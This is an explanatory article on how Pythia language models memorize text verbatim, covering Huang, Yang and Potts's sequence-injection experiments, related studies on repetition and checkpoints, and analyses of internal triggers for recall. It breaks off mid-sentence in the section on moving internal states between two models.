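# Verbatim memorization in language models: the controlled Pythia experiments of Huang, Yang and Potts

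## What verbatim memorization is and how the experiment isolates it

Verbatim memorization is the ability of a language model to output a long, exact stretch of text because that text was in its training data. It raises copyright and privacy concerns. According to a Stanford AI Lab post, The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles and attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduces large parts of articles word for word when prompted with their opening sentences. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered more than 600 training texts from OpenAI's GPT-2, including one that contained an individual's full name, physical address, email address, phone number and fax number.

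Most research on verbatim memorization takes finished models and looks for correlations between the text they reproduce and factors such as how often it occurs in the training data or how large the model is. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Yang and Potts of Stanford ran a more controlled experiment, in which they added new texts to the training data of existing models and measured what the models could then reproduce.

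### Language models, and Pythia in particular

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, its millions or billions of numerical parameters, to make the training text more probable. A training step is one such adjustment, which an optimizer makes after each batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Greedy decoding generates text by repeatedly appending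 the single most probable next token, so it always gives the same output for the same prompt.

Taken literally, the training objective rewards memorizing the continuation of every prefix in the training set. But Carlini and colleagues point out that training sets are so large that models perform nearly as well on new text as on training text, on average. Detecting memorization therefore requires checking individual texts rather than averages.

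The models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention component, which carries information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

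Huang and colleagues needed models whose training they could resume, which requires the weights, the saved checkpoints and the exact data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) had released all three for 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each. The models all read their training data in the same documented order. Half of them trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the other half on a version with near-duplicates removed. Huang and colleagues use the 160m, 2.8b and 6.9b models trained on the deduplicated version, which are named for their parameter counts.

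### Why a match does not prove memorization

The usual test for verbatim memorization is extractability. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model produces it under greedy decoding when prompted with some *k*-token prefix that directly precedes it in the training data. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the prompt "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. A common choice is a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation.

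The test is cheap, since it takes one model and its training data. But it cannot tell recitation from good prediction. The Stanford AI Lab post gives an example from Pythia 6.9b. Prompted with a list of medical abbreviations that breaks off at "SGOT:", the model continues "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and goes on to expand the next abbreviation in the same manner, exactly as in the Pile. The sequence occurs there only once, so it looks like memorization from a single exposure. An earlier checkpoint, saved before training reached that sequence, produces it as well. (Most apparent cases of one-time memorization turn out to be of this kind.)

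Estimates of how often a model reproduces text without having memorized it vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Carlini and colleagues gave prompts from the Pile to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of them exactly, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the Pile, so most matches on that test set come from training. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) report a higher figure in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. They compare the probability of a continuation after its own prefix with its average probability after randomly drawn prefixes. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the standard test labels memorized are likely after many prefixes, which suggests they are common text rather than memorized.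 However, their method infers this from a single model, and they could check it against actual retraining on only 50 text pairs, where the correlation was 0.71.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted every exact copy of the sequences that a model could complete, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. Near-duplicates had survived the deletion, so this figure does not measure how often a model completes unseen text by luck. When they also removed every passage that shared a run of five tokens with a target, about 1% could still be completed, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Near-copies are a difficulty for the Pythia experiment too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats it on OLMo-2, an open model from another family, and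 reports that many of the texts the model completes are software licenses and other boilerplate.

What one needs to know in each case is what the model would have produced had the text never been in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this question into a definition:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

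*A* is the training procedure, *S* is a random subset of the data, and *M* is the share of tokens in text *x* that the trained model predicts correctly. The first term averages *M* over models trained with *x*, and the second averages it over models trained without *x*. A news item written from a template, with hundreds of near-copies in the data, scores close to zero because removing one copy barely changes the model's accuracy on it. Measuring memorization this way requires retraining the model many times. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents. Doing this routinely is not feasible for models with several billion parameters.

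### Two hypotheses

Huang and colleagues want the counterfactual so they can decide between two explanations of how a model recites memorized text. The first is that particular weights or mechanisms, perhaps a few neurons or a single attention head, are dedicated to recalling it. Earlier attempts to locate memorized text in the weights assume this. If it is true, researchers should be able to find those parts and disable them without making the rest of the model worse.

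In the second picture, the model rebuilds the text token by token from features it learned for ordinary language modeling, so the same components produce memorized text and everything else, with no separate store. This would explain earlier findings that blocking a model's exact output does not stop it from producing slight variants, that memorized text turns up after prompts unlike anything in training, and that attempts to remove such text tend to damage the model. The two pictures are ends of a range, since a model could store a few hard tokens of a passage and predict the others. But the two hypotheses imply different things about what kinds of text are easy to memorize and how good a model must be to memorize them, and controlled injection is a way to test this.

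### Injecting a sequence

The method trades full retraining for a short continuation of training. In outline it has four steps.

1. Take a Pythia checkpoint at step *i*.
2. Continue training it for a fixed number of steps on ordinary Pile data. The result is the control model.
3. Go back to the same checkpoint and continue again on the same data in the same order, except that at fixed intervals, counted from a random starting point, a new text replaces the training example at that place. The result is the treatment model.
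4. Prompt the treatment model with parts of the injected text and measure how much of it comes back.

Biderman and colleagues had themselves resumed Pythia's training with altered data, repeating the last 7% with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones to study gender bias. Huang and colleagues' new step is to insert individual texts at a chosen rate. Because the two resulting models differ so little, the researchers can also copy internal states from one into the other, a technique called interchange intervention.

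The experiments use the AdamW optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each new update. A fresh optimizer has no such history, so the first few batches would change the weights far too much. To avoid this, the researchers first train from an earlier checkpoint on a million examples, keep the optimizer's state, discard the weights, and start the actual runs with that state. When they compare two checkpoints, they give both the same state. They tried states from the very beginning of training and from just before step 80,000, and the choice did not change which checkpoints memorized more. Their test of memorization from a single exposure uses a fresh optimizer instead.

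Huang and colleagues chose the injection frequencies by estimating how often memorized and non-memorized sequences occur in the Pile. They settled on one occurrence in 50,000 examples and one in 10,000. The 160m model usually fails to memorize a natural text at the lower rate and very likely succeeds at the higher one. Each run included 4 to 10 injected sequences, which together made up less than 0.04% of the training examples.

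The control model is an approximate counterfactual, as Huang and colleagues say. It lacks the whole group of injected sequences rather than just one, and it also contains the ordinary examples that the injections displaced. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made an exact comparison at small scale. They trained 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters from scratch, in sets whose weights were identical bit for bit until one row of one batch differed, but their results cover only three short passages at one point in training. For texts that recur dozens of times, the displaced examples matter little, and the approximate design is the only practical way to cover several checkpoints and a 2.8b model.

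### The texts

The 100 injected sequences are each 256 tokens long and come from documents published after December 31, 2020, the Pile's cutoff date. The sources are Wikipedia, BBC News, open-access academic papers, quotations from novels, and GitHub code in three new programming languages (Mojo, Gleam and Carbon). The Pile contains all these kinds of text, so the sequences are new to the models but resemble their training data.

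A recent text can still contain old content, since a new article can quote an old one. The researchers therefore checked each text against the Pile with Data Portraits, a tool that stores compact fingerprints of 50-character strings. It never misses a real overlap but sometimes reports a false one, so they looked up the reported cases in infini-gram, a searchable index. No text shares more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. Fifty characters is about 20 tokens, at the average token length that Carlini and colleagues give for the Pile. Liu and colleagues' results show that a model may still be able to complete a text that has no long overlap with its training data. The control model accounts for this possibility, because whatever it can complete does not depend on the injection.

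Each text also has a shuffled version with the same tokens in random order, which removes nearly all predictable structure. If memorization were simply storage, the model should memorize the shuffled text about as well as the original.

### Measuring what comes back

Huang and colleagues measure memorization as a length rather than a yes-or-no result. They use every excerpt of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the injected sequence as a prompt, which gives roughly 900 prompts for a 256-token text. They drop any prompt that contains the first 8 tokens of its continuation, since the model could copy those from the prompt. For each remaining prompt, the model generates 64 tokens by greedy decoding, and they count how many match the original before the first error. The verbatim memorization length is the highest count over all these prompts.

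As a scaled-down example, suppose the injected text is "the ferry to Brannock leaves at dawn from the old stone quay", every word is one token, prompts are two or four tokens long, and the model generates six tokens.

| Prompt | Model's output | Tokens matched |
|---|---|---|
| the ferry | to Brannock leaves at noon every | 4 |
| leaves at | dawn from the old stone wall | 5 |
| to Brannock leaves at | noon from the old stone quay | 0 |

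If no other prompt produces a longer match, the memorization length is 5. The third row scores 0 even though five of its six words are right, because counting stops at the first error.

This measure takes the best result over hundreds of prompts, so it tends to give high scores, which is reasonable for testing whether the text can be recovered at all. It is capped at 64 tokens, so a model that could recite all 256 would score no higher than one that could recite a quarter of them. It also doesn't subtract words that the control model would get right, so a length of five or six is weak evidence of memorization.

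### What the design can vary, and what it gives up

In ordinary training, factors that could affect memorization tend to vary together. Texts that recur thousands of times are often boilerplate, which is easy to predict anyway, and larger models are usually better models. The experimenters separate these factors by injecting text they choose, as often as they choose. They also vary model quality while keeping size fixed by starting from an early or a late checkpoint of the same model. For this comparison, every checkpoint continues training on the same data, from step 80,000 to 82,000.

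The runs differ from Pythia's original training because Huang and colleagues wanted each one to fit on a single GPU. Even so, training the 2.8b model on a million examples took about 16 hours. The last line of the table, calculated from the other lines, gives the weight of one injected sequence in its batch.

| | Original Pythia training | 160m runs | 2.8b runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per example | 2,048 | 256 | 256 |
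| Examples per batch | 1,024 | 128 | 40 |
| Learning rate | varies on a schedule | constant, 2.79 × 10⁻⁴ | constant, 7.46 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One 256-token sequence as a share of the batch | 1/8,192 | 1/128 | 1/40 |

Huang and colleagues expect such differences to matter little as long as control and treatment models share them. That seems right for comparisons between checkpoints, or between natural and shuffled text, but it does not hold for absolute numbers, such as how many repetitions a model needs. An injected sequence has 64 times its normal share of a batch in the 160m runs and about 200 times in the 2.8b runs, which should make each exposure affect the model more. But a text that occurs once in 50,000 examples would return about every 49 steps in the original training, while here it returns every 390 or 1,250 steps, with more updates in between to overwrite it. Nobody has measured how these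 two effects balance, so the repetition counts are best treated as rough estimates.

The researchers use the learning rates that the original schedule had reached at step 80,000, even for early checkpoints. Higher rates led to more memorization at every checkpoint, and the researchers report that the increase was about equal across checkpoints.

The other large restriction is the choice of models. The paper's limitations section lists only Pythia models "up to 2.8b", which is the range used in the repeated-injection runs. The 6.9b model also appears in the survey of natural frequencies, the single-exposure test and a check on the internal analysis. The tests of removal methods use GPT-Neo 125M, which is from another family but was also trained on the Pile.

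## How repetition and model quality affect memorization

Huang and colleagues first looked at how often memorized text occurs in ordinary training data. They drew a million random sequences of 128 tokens from the deduplicated Pile. Pythia 6.9b could reproduce 32 or more tokens verbatim from about 9,000 of them when given a prompt of at most 32 tokens. The researchers took 2,500 of these sequences, picked 16 tokens from the reproduced part of each, and counted exact matches in a sample of about 10 million training examples, roughly a tenth of the data.

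Of the sequences that the model recites, 94% occur at least once per 5 million examples, or about 20 times in the full 98 million. The median sequence that 6.9b recites occurs once in about 110,000 examples, or nearly 900 times in all. The median is one in 100,000 for the 2.8b model and one in 25,000 for the 160m model, so larger models memorize sequences after less repetition. The other 6% are harder to explain, since the model might have memorized them from a single exposure.

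### Texts that seem to need only one exposure

The researchers sorted this 6% by hand and found four types, none of which requires memorization from one exposure.

| Type | Share | How the model can produce the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The text has a fixed form, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary | Code for reading and setting a variable whose name is in the prompt |
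| Variation | 21% | The same text occurs elsewhere with other spacing, punctuation or wording | A Bible verse |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a numbered or repeating pattern | A list of font files in order of size |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common phrases by a rule that the prompt makes clear | A list of medical abbreviations |

The medical list comes from the Stanford AI Lab post, and an earlier checkpoint could already complete it. Its prompt is "AST: aspartate aminotransferase (i.e. SGOT:". AST and SGOT are abbreviations for the same enzyme, so the rule is to write out the full name for each. A model trained on other documents that contain the enzyme names can follow that rule without having seen this list.

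With the variations, the model may well have memorized the text from many near-copies that an exact search misses, so the count understates the model's exposure to it. In the other types, the model need not have memorized the particular text at all. The evidence for this is a little loose because the earlier checkpoints sometimes produced only a close variant of the sequence, so a few tokens may have come from the one exposure. The model may also have seen a text twice even if it occurs only once in the data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the deduplicated Pythia models trained for more than one full pass over their data.

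*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the deletion experiment of Liu and colleagues and found that near-copies mattered a great deal. The researchers chose 1,000 sequences for which OLMo-2-1B, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. A model trained without exact copies of these sequences still completed 74.4% of them. Because many of these texts were boilerplate, the result is better evidence that exact matching undercounts repetition than that models complete unfamiliar text.

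Prashanth and colleagues had sorted memorized text in a similar way. As Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) summarize it in *Guess or Recall?*, a model "recites" text with more than five copies in the training data, "reconstructs" text that follows a template, and "recollects" the rest. Genuine memorization from a few exposures would fall under recollection.

Dentan and colleagues tested whether these labels match differences in the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token position draws on earlier ones. They trained small image-recognition networks to predict a sequence's label from its attention weights in Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. The networks did worst on recollected text, with an F1 score of 64.7%. F1 combines the share of a class that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct. With a simpler division into text the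 model can largely guess from the prompt, other memorized text, and non-memorized text, the networks scored at least 89.0% on every class. The advantage remained after a correction for having fewer classes, which makes the task easier.

Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorization from few exposures may be an illusion. This goes further than their evidence, because they also found that attention weights look much the same whether a text has 50 copies or 1,000. If the number of copies hardly affects attention, a text memorized from three copies should look like any other memorized text, so the classifier's failure to distinguish it is weak evidence for their conclusion. Eichin and colleagues have since reported that models memorize some sequences that appeared five times or fewer in training.

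### A direct test of one exposure

Searching finished models could miss real cases of memorization after a single exposure, so Huang and colleagues also tried to produce one. They continued training the 2.8b and 6.9b models from step 80,000 for 200 steps, inserting a new text only in the first batch. They used 16 of their injected texts, cut to 224 tokens, along with shuffled versions of them. The batches held 8, 32 or 128 examples, and they measured the memorization length every ten steps.

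The memorized length peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure and then fell. Huang and colleagues attribute the delay to the optimizer's momentum, which keeps applying part of an old gradient in later steps. *Train Once, Answer All* reports a similar rise and fall for whole batches. The likelihood of a batch jumped right after the model trained on it, and much of the gain then disappeared.

Larger batches gave shorter matches. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9b model's matches peaked at 12 ± 3.7 tokens on the original texts. Models reproduced only about 5 tokens of the shuffled texts, whatever the batch size or model. Both figures include any tokens the model would have predicted correctly without memorizing the text.

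Real pretraining gives a single text much less weight. The sequence's share of the batch in the test, and then in Pythia's original training, is

$$\frac{224}{128\times 224}=\frac{224}{28{,}672}=\frac{1}{128}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{224}{1{,}024\times 2{,}048}=\frac{224}{2{,}097{,}152}\approx\frac{1}{9{,}362}$$

The second share is about 73 times smaller. The optimizer uses the average gradient over the batch, so a text with a smaller share changes the weights less, though not in exact proportion because AdamW rescales the updates. Two other choices also made memorization more likely in this test. The researchers set the learning rate to about twice its original value at that stage, and they put the text in the first batch, when a fresh optimizer's updates are unusually large.

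If a model reproduces only a dozen tokens under these conditions, it is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage of typical text after one exposure in ordinary training. This conclusion covers models up to 6.9b and can't be extended to models many times larger. Sixteen texts are also too few to rule out rare exceptions.

### Earlier and later checkpoints

To test whether better models memorize more, Huang and colleagues repeatedly injected texts into the training data of the 160m and 2.8b models, starting from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. Each text appeared once per 50,000 or once per 10,000 examples. They measured memorization after 40 exposures for the 160m model and 20 for the 2.8b model.

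Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of text verbatim at both injection rates. The 2.8b model also reproduced more after 20 exposures than the 160m model did after 40. The comparison between checkpoints is better controlled because only the starting weights differ. The two model sizes were also trained with different batch sizes and learning rates.

Huang and colleagues had expected better models to memorize more, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Encoding a token that the model gives probability *p* takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a better model needs fewer bits for the same passage. One can think of those bits as the information training must still supply before the model can recite the passage. The following numbers are invented and assume a passage of 50 tokens and a gain of 10 bits per exposure.

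| Checkpoint and text | Bits per token | Bits for the passage | Exposures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, natural text | 6 | 300 | 30 |
| Late, natural text | 3.5 | 175 | 18 |
| Early, shuffled text | 12 | 600 | 60 |
| Late, shuffled text | 11.5 | 575 | 58 |

Reciting a text takes somewhat less than this, since greedy decoding only requires each correct token to be the most probable one. Still, by the same argument, shuffled text should be harder to memorize than natural text, and a better model should have little advantage on it, because no amount of training makes a random order predictable.

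The first prediction mostly held. Shuffled texts were harder to memorize than the originals, except at the 2.8b model's 10,000-step checkpoint. The gap narrowed at the higher injection rate, especially for the 160m model, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the more frequent exposures. The measure's 64-token cap may also have contributed. Results from a related run imply that the 160m model from step 80,000 recited about 50 tokens on average at this rate, which leaves little room for the originals to score higher.

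This result also counts against the rival hypothesis that a model uses unusual combinations of tokens as labels to find a stored text. If it did, shuffled text should be easier to memorize. Unusual tokens do help with detecting that a text was in the training data, but this takes much less information than getting the model to recite the text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, adding a rare token to a dialogue made the dialogue easier to detect, and going from one copy to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk.

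The results fit the second prediction less well, because later checkpoints also recited longer stretches of shuffled text, which compression alone does not explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that models gradually acquire a general ability to store arbitrary strings, perhaps from web addresses, identifiers and the digits of π in their training data. A simpler explanation is that early checkpoints forget faster. A model at step 1,000 is still changing quickly as it learns from ordinary text, and those changes may overwrite more of the injected text between exposures. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

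The experiments use the training step as a proxy for model quality. Later checkpoints do predict text better, but they also differ from early ones in other ways, including how fast their weights are still changing, so differences in memorization may not be due to quality alone. Comparing models trained for equally long on better and worse data would test the effect of quality more directly.

### Whether memorization peaks early in training

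Testing only three checkpoints could also miss a peak in memorization. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that models absorb the most about 10–20% of the way into training. Pythia trained for about 143,000 steps, so that window runs from roughly step 14,000 to step 29,000, between the second checkpoint (step 10,000) and the third (step 80,000). If memorization peaked there and then declined only partway, it could still be higher at step 80,000 than at step 10,000, and the three results would look like steady growth.

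Huang, Yang and Potts cite Duan and colleagues for this claim, but that paper instead studied membership inference, the task of deciding from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Duan and colleagues scored several methods on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors. On the Pile as a whole, the best method scored only 0.558 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which suggests that most training texts have little detectable effect on the model's outputs.

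They then applied the methods to successive checkpoints, each time comparing 1,000 documents from the preceding 100 steps with 1,000 documents from outside the training data. Scores started near 0.5, rose rapidly over the next few thousand steps and then declined gradually. Scores for Pythia 2.8b, one of the two models in Huang and colleagues' checkpoint experiment, stayed near 0.5 throughout.

This describes a peak, before the 10% mark, in how detectable a text is soon after the model trains on it, so it is not evidence that recitation peaks at 10–20%. Biderman and colleagues also credit Duan and colleagues with showing that later checkpoints more readily memorize text unlike their training data. Huang and colleagues found this with shuffled text, so the citation is probably a mistake.

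There is better evidence that early exposures have a large effect. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), Lesci, Meister and colleagues estimated, across all the Pythia sizes, how much training on a text improves a model's predictions of it. They found that the immediate effect was stronger early in training than late.

This is compatible with longer recitation at later checkpoints, because an early model can gain more from each exposure and still need more exposures to recite a passage. In the invented example, if an exposure gives the early model 12 bits and the late model 10, the early model needs 25 exposures to recite the natural passage and the late one still needs only 18. But if the gain per exposure shrinks faster during training than the number of bits needed, recitation would peak partway through training. Injecting the same texts at several checkpoints between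 steps 10,000 and 80,000 would show whether it does.

### Repetition over a complete training run

The Pythia experiments insert text into a short continuation of training, with small batches. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided that compromise by training models from scratch. They trained their main models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each configuration, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on nearly the same data with book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts added. They first removed documents that matched the additions, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. This makes the counts more reliable than those from a search of existing data.

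The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less from the same number of copies than those trained on 100 billion. Memorization therefore depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the data, as well as on the number of exposures. This fits the earlier concern that training between exposures overwrites part of what a model has learned. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter models. This agrees with the Pythia results, but here the two sizes were trained on the same data.

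Memorization also depended on when the model saw the texts. In six further runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only part of training. The finished model had not memorized the texts if all the copies came in the first quarter, but if they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. Saved checkpoints show the model forgetting the texts once the exposures stop, so it could learn an early text well and still forget it by the end. Wei and colleagues were therefore measuring the memorization that remained after training, whereas Huang and colleagues measured what a model could recite while it was still being shown the texts.

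In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books more easily than passages from obscure ones, because other documents discuss popular books more. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed only a slight one. Familiarity with a book's subject seems to matter much less than whether the words come in a natural order.

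The number of copies needed to detect memorization depends heavily on the test. For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned significantly higher probability to texts it had seen four times than to unseen ones, but exact recitation showed a difference only from 16 copies. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is about one per 6 billion. For Pythia 6.9b, 94% of recited sequences pass a threshold of one copy per 5 million examples, or about 10 billion tokens. The two frequencies are similar, although they come from different methods, models and texts.

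For some test questions, a single copy in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, where the model writes a short factual answer, and on HellaSwag and PIQA, where it chooses among given options. A single exposure can change a model's answers even though it rarely leads to a long recitation. Choosing between two answers takes at most one bit of information, while a 32-token passage takes 112 bits at the late checkpoint's invented rate of 3.5 bits per token. The effect of a few copies can still be small. In *Train Once, Answer All*, four copies of a test question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

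## What triggers recall inside the model

Counting repetitions and comparing checkpoints shows when a model can recite a text. To study how it does so, Huang and colleagues altered a model's internal states during recitation and recorded which alterations stopped it from reproducing the text. If a dedicated mechanism retrieves the whole passage at once, some state in the prompt should control every token, whereas different tokens should depend on different states if the model rebuilds the passage piece by piece.

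### Swapping one state at a time

Huang and colleagues' main example is the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which is in the Pile. In it, "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four Privet Drive" insist that they are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". According to the notes published with the paper's code, Pythia 6.9b produces the full sentence when given only "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of". A prompt that makes a model produce a memorized continuation is called a trigger prefix.

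The test is an interchange intervention. To find out whether "thank" depends on "Dursley", it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence up to "perfectly normal," and confirm that its top prediction is "thank".
2. Run the model on a random passage from the Pile. Save the residual stream vector at one layer, say layer 9, at the position that "Dursley" has in the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the vector at that layer and position with the saved one. Everything the model computes afterwards uses the replacement.
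4. Check whether "thank" is still the top prediction.

The researchers repeat this with other random passages and at every layer and position in the trigger prefix. To test "much", they add "thank you very" to the end of the prompt and swap states in the trigger prefix as before. A state from a random passage is very unlikely to resemble the original, so if the prediction stays the same, the model did not need the information in the original state.

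In the Stanford AI Lab post, "thank" depends on the state at "Dursley" around layer 9, while "much" depends only on "very" and "thank", which the model has just generated. Almost any English-language model would predict "much" after "thank you very", so producing it hardly requires memorization.

### Scoring the dependence

Let $q_l$ be the share of swaps at location $l$ after which the model no longer predicts the memorized token. The dependency score and the dependency count for the token at step $t$ are then

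$$d_t=\max_{l\in L} q_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_t=\sum_{l\in L}\mathbb{1}[q_l>0.1]$$

where $L$ contains every layer at every position of the trigger prefix. The score is 1 if swaps at some location always destroy the token, and 0 if no swap ever does. The count is the number of locations with more than a weak effect. If swaps at three locations change the prediction 90%, 30% and 5% of the time, and swaps elsewhere never do, the score is 0.9 and the count is 2.

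The definitions above follow Huang and colleagues' explanation of the score instead of the formula in their preprint, which is one minus the highest share of swaps that *leave* the memorized token in place. That formula can't be what they computed. Some locations never affect the token, such as the last layer at an early position, which no later computation uses. Swaps there always leave the token in place, so every token would score 0. Yet they state that the first recited token always scores 1, because the last layer's state at the end of the prompt directly determines it.

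The stated injection rate for this experiment, one in 10 million examples, must also be a mistake. The training run had only about 2 million examples, so at that rate most of the texts would never have appeared. The intended rate is probably one in 10,000, the rate used elsewhere with the same checkpoint.

Huang, Yang and Potts analyzed 50 injected sequences, both natural and shuffled, in the 160M model whose training they had continued from step 80,000. Many recited tokens did not depend on the trigger prefix, and the share that depended on it shrank as the recitation went on. Where tokens did depend on the prefix, the dependencies often followed the grammar of the sentence, with an object depending on the verb before it and a closing parenthesis on the opening one. In text without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the trigger, particularly on its rarer words. This may partly explain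 why natural text is easier to memorize than shuffled text.

Where a token did depend on the trigger, the dependence usually reached into the middle layers. At layer 4 of the model's 12, a swap still mattered at about one location on average. The pretrained 6.9b model showed similar patterns on 50 sequences it had memorized from the Pile. Dentan and colleagues found that in the upper layers of Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, strong attention to the few preceding tokens distinguished recalled text. This is compatible with the results above, since one would expect such attention if a model fills in much of a passage from its immediate context.

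Swapping one state at a time can miss dependencies, though. Suppose the surname and the street name are each enough to produce a token in the continuation. Swapping either one alone then changes nothing, so the token scores 0 even though it depends on the prompt. The experiment may overstate how many tokens are independent of the trigger.

### Which changes to the prompt the model tolerates

The Harry Potter example provides some evidence of this kind of redundancy. Huang and colleagues reworded the prompt and checked whether the 6.9b model still continued with "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The table lists seven of their prompts, broken into parts.

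| Family | Address | Wording | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr and Mrs Slytherin | number twenty-one, Privet Drive | proud to say | Memorized |
| Mr and Mrs Dursley | number four, Oak Street | proud to say | Memorized |
| The Dursley family | number four, Privet Drive | pleased to declare | Memorized |
| Mr and Mrs Weasley | "residing at four Privet Drive" | proud to say | Memorized |
| Mr and Mrs Weasley | number four, Privet Drive | proud to say | They are expecting a first child |
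| Mr and Mrs Kingsley | number four, Privet Drive | proud to say | They have a baby boy |
| Mr and Mrs Dursley | number four, Privet Drive | glad to say | They are delighted to have a young man staying |

No single word is necessary. The model can recite the line without "Dursley", without the right street and without "proud". Huang and colleagues conclude that the trigger is a set of abstract states that many different prompts can produce, and they call "verbatim memorization" something of a misnomer. Slytherin and Weasley are both names from the books, which fits the idea that the model responds to a feature like "Harry Potter character".

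But the failures are hard to explain that way. The Weasley prompt works with the looser wording and fails with wording closer to the original. Changing only "proud" to "glad" loses the line, while "pleased to declare" keeps it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that similar meaning is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for recall. They report that related substitutions work more often than random ones, but give no rates.

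The choice of sentence is also a problem, because people have quoted, adapted and parodied it across the web. The model may still recall the sentence when the surname is changed because its training data included versions with different surnames. Rewording the prompts for the injected texts would be a cleaner test, since the model was trained on only one form of each text.

The middle-layer result is weaker evidence for abstraction than it sounds. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector at layer 4 or 9 can still contain the identity of the original word alongside whatever the model has computed about it. A swap removes both, so it shows that the model was still using that position at that depth, but not whether it was using the word's identity or the computed information.

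"Abstract" here means that the cue can survive some changes of wording. The output is still exact, so the model is not storing the gist of the passage and rephrasing it. This description does not apply to every kind of text. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 models repeatedly on random strings of letters. With more exposures, the models needed shorter exact prefixes to recall the next letter. They were also considerably more accurate when the wider context showed which letters the string was made of. Neither cue involves meaning, and phone numbers and passwords are more like random strings than prose.

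"Distributed" means that no single state in the trigger prefix holds the whole passage and different tokens depend on states at different positions. The term refers to positions in the text and gives little information about how many of the model's weights are involved. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about memorized labels in reasoning tasks. In that study, disabling important attention heads did only moderate damage, which suggests that the models drew on several input tokens and intermediate results rather than looking up a label by a single key.

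A text's position in the training context can also affect recall. In an experiment with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated training sequence with unrelated book excerpts. When prompted with the remaining text, the models showed little or no memorization, however often it had appeared in training. In the Pythia runs, each injected text filled a whole 256-token example, so it always began at the start of the context. Recall may be harder to trigger for texts deep inside long documents.

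### Moving states between two models

Huang and colleagues then used their pairs of models to test whether recitation relies on ordinary language modeling. They ran the control model, which had not been trained on the injected text, on a trigger prefix and replaced some of its states with the treatment model's states from the same prompt. If the control model then produces the memorized token, the transferred states contained enough information for the control's own weights to produce it.

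The vector that leaves a layer is the sum of the vector that entered it, the attention output and the MLP output. To test the MLP at layer $i$, the researchers compared three versions of the swap:

- **None:** the control receives the treatment model's incoming vector and attention output, but its MLP still works from the control's own input. The success rate is $p_{\text{none}}$.
- **In:** the control's MLP also receives the treatment model's input, which it processes with the control's weights. The success rate is $p_{\text{in}}$.
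- **Out:** the treatment model's MLP output replaces the control's. The success rate is $p_{\text{out}}$.

The ratio *R* is the part of the MLP's effect that the control's weights can reproduce:

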